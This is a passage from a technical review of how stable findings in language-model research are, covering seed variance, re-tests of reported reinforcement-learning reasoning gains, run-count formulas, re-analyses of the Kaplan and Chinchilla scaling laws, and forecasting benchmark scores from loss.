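|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, without lettered options | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
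| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

Scores vary most between seeds on the two smallest benchmarks. On several benchmarks, the variation between seeds is smaller than the error from the choice of questions, partly because all ten models answer the same questions, so a question that every model gets right adds nothing to the seed variation. But on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the seed matters more than the choice of questions.

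MMLU usually gives a model four lettered options and requires it to pick a letter, and these models did no better than chance in that format. When Madaan and colleagues had the models score the text of each answer instead, accuracy rose by 11.6 points and the seed variation fell by more than half. The number of questions therefore doesn't explain the MMLU result. A stable benchmark must suit the models' ability as well as contain enough questions.

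Larger models may vary less. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.6 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters and less than 0.1 for models with 3.3 billion. But these figures come from only three runs each, so they are as rough as the estimate from the Greek study.

### Do reported gains in reasoning survive?

In 2025, many groups announced that reinforcement learning had made small language models better at mathematics. During this training, a model attempts problems, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues re-tested a number of these models under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

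A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same trained model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing the seed for evaluation rather than training. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

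All the models in this table started from the same small DeepSeek model. The scores are mean percentages, with the standard deviation between evaluations. The AIME scores come from ten evaluations and the MATH500 scores from three.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
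| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, including AIME, but the re-test found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only DeepScaleR had clearly improved across benchmarks. The ± figures describe a single evaluation, so they make the comparison look less certain than it is. The mean of ten evaluations is about three times as precise, which puts DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 at roughly three standard errors. But each method has only one trained model, so this result doesn't show whether training again with DeepScaleR's recipe would produce a similar gain.

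Reinforcement learning had much larger effects on models without earlier training in reasoning. One method, Oat-Zero, raised the MATH500 score of such a model from 51.7% to 73.5%, far more than the variation between evaluations.

Some other gains disappeared because the starting models had been scored too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting models than standard evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when correctly tested. Extra seeds would not have revealed this, because the error affected every evaluation of the starting model.

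By 2026 more papers were repeating the training itself. *SD-Search* (2026) covers models that answer questions by searching for information, *PRIOR* (2026) models that use tools to examine images, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) models that solve mathematics problems, and *MLToolBench* (2026) agents that develop machine-learning systems. Each compares two ways of training a model:

| Task | Parameters | Runs per method | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Mean gain (points) |
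|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3 billion | 5 | 0.8 for both methods | 2.4 |
| Images | 7 billion | 3 | 1.1 for one, 0.2 for the other | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | 7 billion | 3 | 0.4 for both methods | 2.2 |
| Machine learning | 35 billion | 3 | 1.0 for the weaker method | 20.8 |

These gains all persisted when the seed changed, as did the agents' smaller gain of 5.0 points on unfamiliar tasks. They are probably a favourable sample, since researchers whose gain disappears with a second seed have less reason to publish it. Scores on small tests also varied more than the averages show. In *SD-Search*, the standard deviation was at most 1 point on the largest test sets but 2.2 to 2.8 points on one with 125 questions. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) repeated a standard method three times. The method's average over six mathematics benchmarks stayed within 0.7 points, while its AIME 2024 score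 ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%.

Smaller gains can depend on the seed. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), adding noise inside a model during reinforcement learning gave a significant improvement with one seed (p = 0.0007) but not the other (p = 0.09). The researchers point out that a significance test on single runs compares two particular checkpoints, not two methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, accepts a single run as evidence that a method is faster, but not that it raises accuracy by 2 points.

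### How many runs does a comparison need?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs n that each method needs:

n ≈ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation across runs and Δ is the true difference between the methods. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and for the 90% that Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted, it is 1.28.

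If the standard deviation and the true difference are both 1 point, then n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 2 × 7.84 = 15.7, or about 16 runs per method. For 90% power it is 21. Only the ratio of σ to Δ matters, and its square determines the number of runs:

| Standard deviation (points) | True difference (points) | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 63 |
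| 2.5 | 1 | 98 |

The last row roughly matches the 125-question test in *SD-Search*. Using a larger test set would take far fewer resources than 98 training runs. With very few runs, the formula is too optimistic because researchers must also estimate σ from those runs. If the standard deviation is 1 point, three runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more.

Researchers can often use fewer runs by pairing them, so that each run of one method shares something, such as a seed, with a run of the other. The number needed then depends on how much the difference between the methods varies from pair to pair. *The Illusion of Diversity* used the same three seeds for both methods. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points, which vary less than the scores themselves.

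Pairing runs helps most when they have a lot in common. Sellam and colleagues gave each of their BERT models a short final stage of training on pronoun-swapped text. The bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this stage and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Because these ranges overlap, comparing two unrelated checkpoints could have suggested that the training increased bias. Comparing each model with its own earlier version showed an average fall of 0.16 (p = 0.001). Sharing a seed may help less when two models train from scratch, because tiny changes can easily lead training to a different model.

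If one method wins with all three shared seeds, that is weak evidence that it is better, because one of two equally good methods would win all three comparisons a quarter of the time. In *MLToolBench*, every run of the better method beat every run of the other, which is stronger evidence. With three runs each, two equally good methods would produce this result in favour of a method named in advance 1 time in 20.

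The formula also assumes that scores spread roughly evenly around their mean. This may not hold for the three Greek runs, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the one low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. If runs fall into two clusters, as they do for some abilities that seem to appear suddenly, the share of failed runs is more informative than the mean.

Adding runs does not reduce the error that comes from having few problems, because every run uses the same problems. With 30 AIME problems, even 100 runs per method would leave it uncertain whether the higher-scoring method would also score higher on 30 different problems.

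## Do scaling laws survive a different analysis?

Researchers fit a scaling law to dozens or hundreds of runs, so one unlucky seed distorts the result less than it would in a comparison of two models. But they have to decide which parameters to count, how carefully to tune each model and how to fit the curve. Re-analyses have mostly confirmed that loss falls smoothly as models and data grow, and that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. But the exponents have kept changing, so the predictions for models far larger than those in the data have changed too.

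### The formula and the best use of a budget

The most widely used scaling law gives the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate all five constants (E, A, B, α and β) from their runs. The exponents determine how fast the two extra losses shrink. If α is 0.35, making the model ten times larger divides A/N^α by about 2.2.

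Larger models and more data both need more computing power, or compute. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and usually approximate it as:

C ≈ 6ND

Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed budget C, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and finding the minimum gives the best model size:

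N* = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β)

The best number of tokens scales as C^(1−a), so the best ratio of tokens to parameters scales as C^(1−2a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and the best ratio is the same for every compute budget. If a is above 0.5, most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. In most of the disputes below, the stability target is a or the ratio that follows from it.

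One published set of constants is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants and a budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, the model with the lowest predicted loss has 73 billion parameters and trains on 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 per parameter. Its predicted loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, about 0.08 comes from limited model size and about 0.08 comes from limited data.

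### Two conflicting recommendations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power a, with a = 0.73. By this estimate, developers with ten times the compute should make a model 5.4 times larger but give it only 1.9 times as much data. This advice influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models.

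Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and estimated the best allocation in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text and noted which size did best at each compute budget. Second, they compared models of different sizes at fixed budgets and fitted a parabola to find the best size. Third, they fitted the loss formula directly to all the runs. They estimated that a is about 0.5, so ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

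DeepMind then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was a quarter of the size, but it outperformed Gopher. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. It is only weak evidence for the exact exponent, because a model sized using a = 0.55 might also have beaten Gopher.

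### Why the two studies disagreed

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, started from a close copy of the 2020 set-up and changed one feature at a time until they reached Chinchilla's result. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters. The table shows their estimates for RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the last row returns to training without learning-rate decay.

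| Set-up | Exponent a | 95% interval | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the final layer | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the budget | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 | 14 to 16 |

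(The copy should be compared with 0.88, which is what Kaplan and colleagues found before they corrected for the size of their training batches.)

The final layer of a language model turns its activations into a prediction for every possible token. Leaving this layer out of the count underestimated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

Warm-up is the first part of training, when the training program gradually raises the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). In the 2020 set-up, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. This was too long for small models, which had to train on more text than they should have needed just to finish it. The batches were also too large for small models. Each adjustment used half a million tokens, so the best small models got only a few hundred adjustments in total.

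All these problems hurt small models more than large ones, which tilts the fitted line. Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected that the cause was the 2020 study's learning-rate schedule, which was not suited to each run. But Porian and colleagues found that correcting the schedule moved the exponent a only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they reached 0.50 without any learning-rate decay. The result also held on a second data set, where a was 0.52 even though they had tuned the settings only on RefinedWeb.

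Every interval in the table is narrow. Someone who saw only the first row would have no reason to suspect that a better-tuned set-up would give 0.50. The intervals come from adding noise to the measured losses and refitting, so they don't include uncertainty about how to train the models or count their parameters.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that Chinchilla's formula was right and calculated what the 2020 study would have measured. That study had left embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, out of its parameter counts. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters but less than 5% of one with a billion. They simulated 20 models across the 2020 study's range of sizes, which started below 1,000 parameters, and left embeddings out of the counts. The fitted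 a was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They checked this by training five tiny models and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

If embeddings are left out, the relationship between compute and the best model size curves on a logarithmic plot, so it is not a power law. Over a limited range, a straight line fits well enough to hide the curve, but extending that line to large models predicts the wrong best size.

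The two explanations overlap but weight the causes differently. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, but in the stepwise experiment by Porian and colleagues, counting the final layer closed only about 40% of it. Some of the models Pearce and Song simulated were much smaller, which makes the count matter more. The share credited to each correction in the stepwise experiment may also depend on the order in which the corrections were made.

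### The fit that stopped too early

Chinchilla's own analysis contained a smaller inconsistency. The direct fit gave an a of 0.454, while the two other methods gave about 0.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to repeat the direct fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not released the data, so they recovered it from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot's position gave a run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they set aside five that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

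| Constant | Published value | Refitted value | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The published interval for a ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The refit gave an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, which is 50 times wider. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published precision would have taken about 600,000 runs, or 50² = 2,500 times the 240 in the refit, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

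One of Chinchilla's lead authors later explained that the fitting routine had stopped before it reached the best fit. Such a routine starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until further changes bring almost no improvement. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look tiny. The routine also stopped too early when they used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. Each refit to resampled data hardly moved from its starting point, so the results were almost identical and the interval was far too narrow.

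The paper also worsened the fit by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical run on 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits removed most of the visible misfit, but the recommendations still differed.

The published constants implied a best ratio of roughly 70 training tokens per parameter, even though DeepMind had trained Chinchilla itself at a ratio of 20. The implied ratio depends on the compute budget and the rounding. At Chinchilla's budget, the rounded constants give 93 and the unrounded ones 59. After the refit, the best ratio was about 20, in line with the other two methods.

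Under the refitted formula, training at 70 tokens per parameter on Chinchilla's compute budget would raise the loss by only about 0.2%, because the loss curve is very flat near its minimum. But a model with the optimal ratio could reach the same loss with about 15% less compute, so the error is more serious when judged by compute than by loss.

The new exponent also changes with the analysis. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) refitted 217 of the recovered runs and got values of a from 0.557 to 0.567, depending on how they measured the error of the fit, and values of β above 0.366. Besiroglu and colleagues had also found a higher β when they put the five outliers back, so the choice of runs may explain much of the difference.

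The next table shows why such small differences matter. It gives the best ratio of tokens to parameters at 1,000 times some starting budget, assuming that 20 tokens per parameter is best at the starting budget.

| Source of the exponent | a | Best tokens per parameter with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Published direct fit | 0.454 | 38 |
| Exactly equal scaling | 0.500 | 20 |
| Refit to 240 runs | 0.513 | 17 |
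| Refit to 217 runs, logarithm of the loss | 0.557 | 9 |
| Refit to 217 runs, loss itself | 0.567 | 8 |
| The 2020 study | 0.730 | 0.8 |

All the Chinchilla refits also depend on the same data points from one chart. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a different formula to these points and four other published collections of runs. Any error in the original losses would affect all of these refits.

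### How much do other fitting choices matter?

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that a typical analysis would be hard for outsiders to repeat. Forty-five of the papers stated a numerical scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted it. Nineteen supplied their analysis code, and 17 released the scores or checkpoints behind the fit. Most papers that reported the number of data points in the fit used fewer than 50.

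They also ran something close to a multiverse analysis, although they mostly varied one choice at a time instead of testing every combination. They refitted three data sets: the recovered Chinchilla runs, the runs from the stepwise study, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every choice they tested affected the result to some degree.

The estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters also depended on the range of the data. For large budgets, fitting the law only to models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18, while fitting it only to models trained on at least 22 gave one above 22. Researchers who already believe that 20 is about right, and choose their runs accordingly, may therefore find what they expected.

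The starting guess can have a similar effect. On the Chinchilla runs, a search that began from DeepMind's published constants ended almost exactly where it started, while a search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit elsewhere. On Li and colleagues' own models, however, the search from 4,500 points gave the law that differed most from Chinchilla's. Apparently, many combinations of constants fit fairly well but imply different allocations, so Breiman's Rashomon effect occurs even in a formula with only five constants.

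Some researchers make the fit more stable by requiring α and β to be equal. This brought the result close to Chinchilla's on all three data sets, but it isn't evidence for equal scaling, because the constraint assumes equal scaling. The formula from the 2020 study repeatedly implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point, which basic screening would rule out.

Li and colleagues propose a checklist for papers on scaling laws. It covers four stages:

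- **The formula:** its form, its variables and what it assumes about how they interact.
- **Training:** how many models, of what sizes and on what data, how the researchers counted parameters and compute, and how they chose the training settings.
- **Data collection:** which checkpoints they evaluated, on what metric, and whether they smoothed or otherwise altered the scores.
- **Fitting:** the measure of error, the algorithm, its starting values, any excluded runs and how they checked the result.

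A complete checklist would have made the early-stopping problem much easier to find. But Li and colleagues decline to prescribe a standard procedure, because they do not know of one that guarantees a good fit.

### A bias that more runs would not remove

Because of these difficulties, many developers use the parabola method instead of the direct fit. They choose several compute budgets, train models of different sizes at each, and plot loss against the logarithm of model size. For each budget, they fit a parabola, and its lowest point gives the best model size. They then plot the best sizes against budget on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line, whose slope is the exponent *a*. DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek have used this method.

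Czech and colleagues showed that fitting a parabola to the loss curve can give wrong answers even on noise-free data. A parabola is symmetrical, but the true loss curve is symmetrical only if α and β are equal. Otherwise, the parabola's lowest point lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. If researchers cover the same relative range of model sizes at every budget, the shift is always the same percentage, so the exponent is correct but every predicted model size is off by the same factor. With constants close to Chinchilla's, this error is 0.3% if the sizes run from half to twice the best one, and about 4% if they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one.

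A larger error arises when researchers guess wrongly where the minimum will be and test mostly models that are too big or too small. If the guess gets worse as budgets grow, the exponent changes too. Czech and colleagues see signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3 models.

They recovered the Llama 3 data from a chart and fitted it with both the parabola method and the direct fit. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did. They estimated that using this count would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. After they removed off-centre points and budgets where the curve was nearly flat, the two methods almost agreed.

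The dollar figure assumes that the loss formula is correct and that the direct fit is close to the truth. Still, the finding weakens one argument for the Chinchilla refit. Besiroglu and colleagues took the refit's agreement with the parabola method as further evidence that the refit was right, but the parabola method itself has errors.

This bias showed up only when someone analysed the same runs with a different method. Neither extra seeds nor a bootstrap of the parabola fits would have revealed it.

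### Does it matter how researchers count parameters?

How parameters are counted mattered a great deal in the conflict between the 2020 and 2022 studies, but two later papers found that it hardly matters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper didn't match its descriptions of the models. A standard formula gave counts that differed from the reported ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Another formula, which counts slightly more parameters in each layer, matched the reported counts for 44 of the 50. They refitted the law with each of the three sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

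They then distorted the parameter counts to see what it would take to change the result. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponents almost unchanged and only shifted the ratio up or down. Random noise mainly made the estimates less certain. Adding a constant to every count, or subtracting one, changed the result far more. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million parameters, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays near 0.37, a falls from about 0.65 to 0.43. Distortions that stretched or compressed the range of model sizes also tilted the trend.

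An added constant has this effect because it changes small models much more than large ones. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the size of the smallest Chinchilla model but increases the largest by about 0.25%. Leaving out embeddings distorts parameter counts in roughly the same way, though the number of embedding parameters grows somewhat with model size.

The other paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), compared six ways of counting the parameters of small models (4 to 34 million), where embeddings ought to matter most. Every count gave a reasonable scaling law.

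| Study | Difference in counting | What they measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and Song | Embeddings left out, very small models included | Exponent a | Rises from about 0.5 to 0.74–0.78 |
| Porian and colleagues | Final layer left out | Exponent a | Rises from 0.71 to 0.84 |
| Li and colleagues | Embeddings left out of model size, in the stepwise study's runs | Best model size | Large, and growing with scale |
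| Schaeffer and colleagues | Three counts that differ by up to 15.2% | Tokens per parameter | Stays near 20 |
| Lourie and colleagues | Six counts, with or without embeddings, final layer and attention | Fit and prediction of loss | Small |

Most of these results are compatible. The three Chinchilla counts differ by fairly similar percentages for all models, and such differences barely affect an exponent. Lourie and colleagues also tested a different question, whether the law predicts the loss of somewhat larger models. A law can predict that loss well under several counts even if each count gives a different value of a.

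Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their tests support this for parameter counts. But every test used the same runs, formula and fitting code, and the Chinchilla refits above show that changing the runs can change the value of *a* by 0.05.

### How much tuning does a scaling law need?

Before training, researchers must choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Poor choices raise the loss, so a scaling law fitted to badly tuned models partly reflects the poor tuning. Li and colleagues found that using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of the best one for each, greatly changed their fitted law.

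Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, measured how much tuning is enough. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each size they tried a number of randomly chosen combinations of hyperparameters:

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy for a reliable estimate |
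| 64 | A clear law, but imprecise predictions |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models were much harder to tune. Among the 4-million-parameter models, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. A search of four combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. With little tuning, the small models will usually look worse than they should, which distorts the slope the same way the long warm-up did in the 2020 study.

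This finding also changes how to interpret earlier failures. Li and colleagues' survey, among others, led researchers to regard scaling laws based on very small models as unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that such laws exist but appear only after far more tuning than most groups attempt. So much tuning is feasible with small models because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million parameters.

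Learning-rate decay can matter a lot for predicting the loss and very little for deciding how to divide a compute budget. Lourie and colleagues found that adding decay cut the squared error of their predictions by 98%. In the stepwise study, Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially for small and large models alike but hardly changed the best way to divide the budget.

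### How far can researchers extend the curve?

None of these re-analyses overturned the basic trend. With adequate tuning, loss falls along a smooth curve close to a power law, even for models of a few million parameters. Roughly equal scaling has also held up. Leaving aside the uncorrected set-ups and the deliberate distortions, the estimates of a lie between about 0.45 and 0.57, well below the 2020 value of 0.73. That range is only an informal perturbation interval, because it comes from whatever analyses people happened to publish, but it is a far better guide to the uncertainty than 0.454 to 0.455.

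The range is narrow enough to guide a training run near the sizes already tested, but it becomes a problem for much larger runs. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that their refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's budget. That interval reflects only the limited number of runs, and other choices of runs or formula would widen it.

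Chinchilla's formula itself may also be wrong in ways that matter only far outside the range of the runs it was fitted to. It adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. The 2020 formula let the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both formulas and compares the result with Chinchilla's on several collections of runs. On one collection, Farseer, Chinchilla's formula and the new one each explained over 99% of the variation. Yet the error of Chinchilla's formula was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it (2.46 against 0.77). The new formula's error was about half that of Chinchilla's inside the range (0.41) but only slightly smaller far outside it (2.32).

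When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the same collection, the new formula predicted much better far outside the range, with an error of 1.57 against 9.82. So a close fit to the available runs doesn't show which formula will predict best, and the size of the advantage depends on which runs researchers have.

Even with the right formula, small models provide little information about E. Their loss is still far above it, so many values of E fit the data almost equally well. For very large models, however, E makes up most of the predicted loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of their runs. The curves agreed near the data and then drifted apart, because the estimates of E varied widely. (Forecasts of scores on particular tasks need a further step from loss to performance, with errors of its own.)

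This uncertainty can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared language models that rescale their activations before each processing step (pre-norm) with models that do so afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm was better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate E for each design, the curves crossed and predicted that post-norm would be better at larger sizes. When they required both designs to share one E, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both versions predicted the losses of the held-out models about equally well, so they could not tell which assumption was right. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had tested.

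## Do forecasts of task performance carry over between setups?

Developers can use a forecast of loss to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but they usually want to know whether it will answer exam questions or write working programs. Loss is an average over every token in a sample of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any one task. A multiple-choice score depends only on whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The probability of the right option can therefore rise steadily without improving the score, as long as a wrong option remains more probable. Forecasting a score requires an extra step, from loss to score, which is much less stable than the step from scale to loss.

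### The two-step method

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, first fitted a scaling law that predicts loss from a model's size and training data. They then fitted a curve that predicts the score from the loss. If y is accuracy and x is loss, the curve is:

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

The constant b is the accuracy of a model with a very high loss, often close to random guessing. Since c is negative, accuracy rises as loss falls. (Gadre and colleagues wrote the same curve for the error rate.)

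In an invented example with four-option questions, a is 900, c is −1.5 and b is 25. A loss of 3.0 then gives an accuracy of 35%, a loss of 2.5 gives 46% and a loss of 2.0 gives 70%. If the forecast loss is 2.05 and the true loss is 2.00, the forecast accuracy is 3.2 points too low. Errors in a, b and c can cause larger errors in the forecast, because researchers have to estimate them from small models, whose scores may hardly differ from b.

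Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three text collections. They forecast the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from six smaller runs, which together took about a twentieth of the compute. The table shows how far off the forecasts were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
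| C4 | 0.14 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 |
| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94 | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 |

An 80% miss would be, for example, forecasting that a model will get 54% of questions wrong when it actually gets 30% wrong. The average does much better, presumably because misses in opposite directions cancel out.

The 0.05% error is probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six runs out of the second fit, the error rose to 10.64%. They also chose the 17 tasks because at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance on each of them. This is a sensible screen, but it leaves little evidence about how well the forecasts work on tasks that small models cannot yet do.

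### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same models and looked at all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested them, one at a time. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed the curve closely. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

| Kind of scaling | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
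| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then climbs steeply |

(Whether the steep climbs are real is a separate dispute.)

The tests included BoolQ, HellaSwag and parts of BIG-Bench, all of which researchers use widely. But the 39% applies to these models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters. Some tasks were too hard for most of them, and a trend might appear in larger models. Lourie, Hu and Cho also give no numerical cut-off for a "predictable" task, so another analyst might have counted a few more or fewer than 18.

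The count is consistent with the accurate forecasts of the average. A developer can use the average to get a general idea of how good a model will be, but can predict when a model will manage a particular task only if that task is among the predictable ones.

### Changing the validation text

Developers often want to know which training text will produce the better model. They can't compare each model's loss on its own training data, because some text is easier to predict. They have to measure every model's loss on the same validation text, and no choice of that text is obviously correct.

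Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, which is filtered web text, with models trained on RedPajama. They measured the loss on C4 and then on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Both training sets give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

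A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, whereas C4 contains very little. A model trained on C4 will have a high loss on code even if its English is good, so its score looks high for that loss.

The two columns show the same models and scores and differ only in the horizontal axis, so the reversal is in which training set gives the higher score at equal loss. It would not appear in a plot of scores against compute. But the two-step method depends on the relation between loss and score. A developer who took a steeper curve as evidence of better data could pick either corpus, depending on the validation text.

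### The same task in two studies

Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared the results with those of another project, *DataDecide* (2025), which shared ten tasks with the first. They measured the loss on C4 of 200 *DataDecide* checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, so that both sets of results had the same axes.

CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in the first study but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*. MMLU scores improved with scale in both, but the curves had very different shapes and amounts of noise. The studies differed in model architecture, prompts, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the format of the questions. The first also gave fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA, which raises the score expected from guessing. Because the studies differed in so many ways, this comparison can't show which differences mattered.

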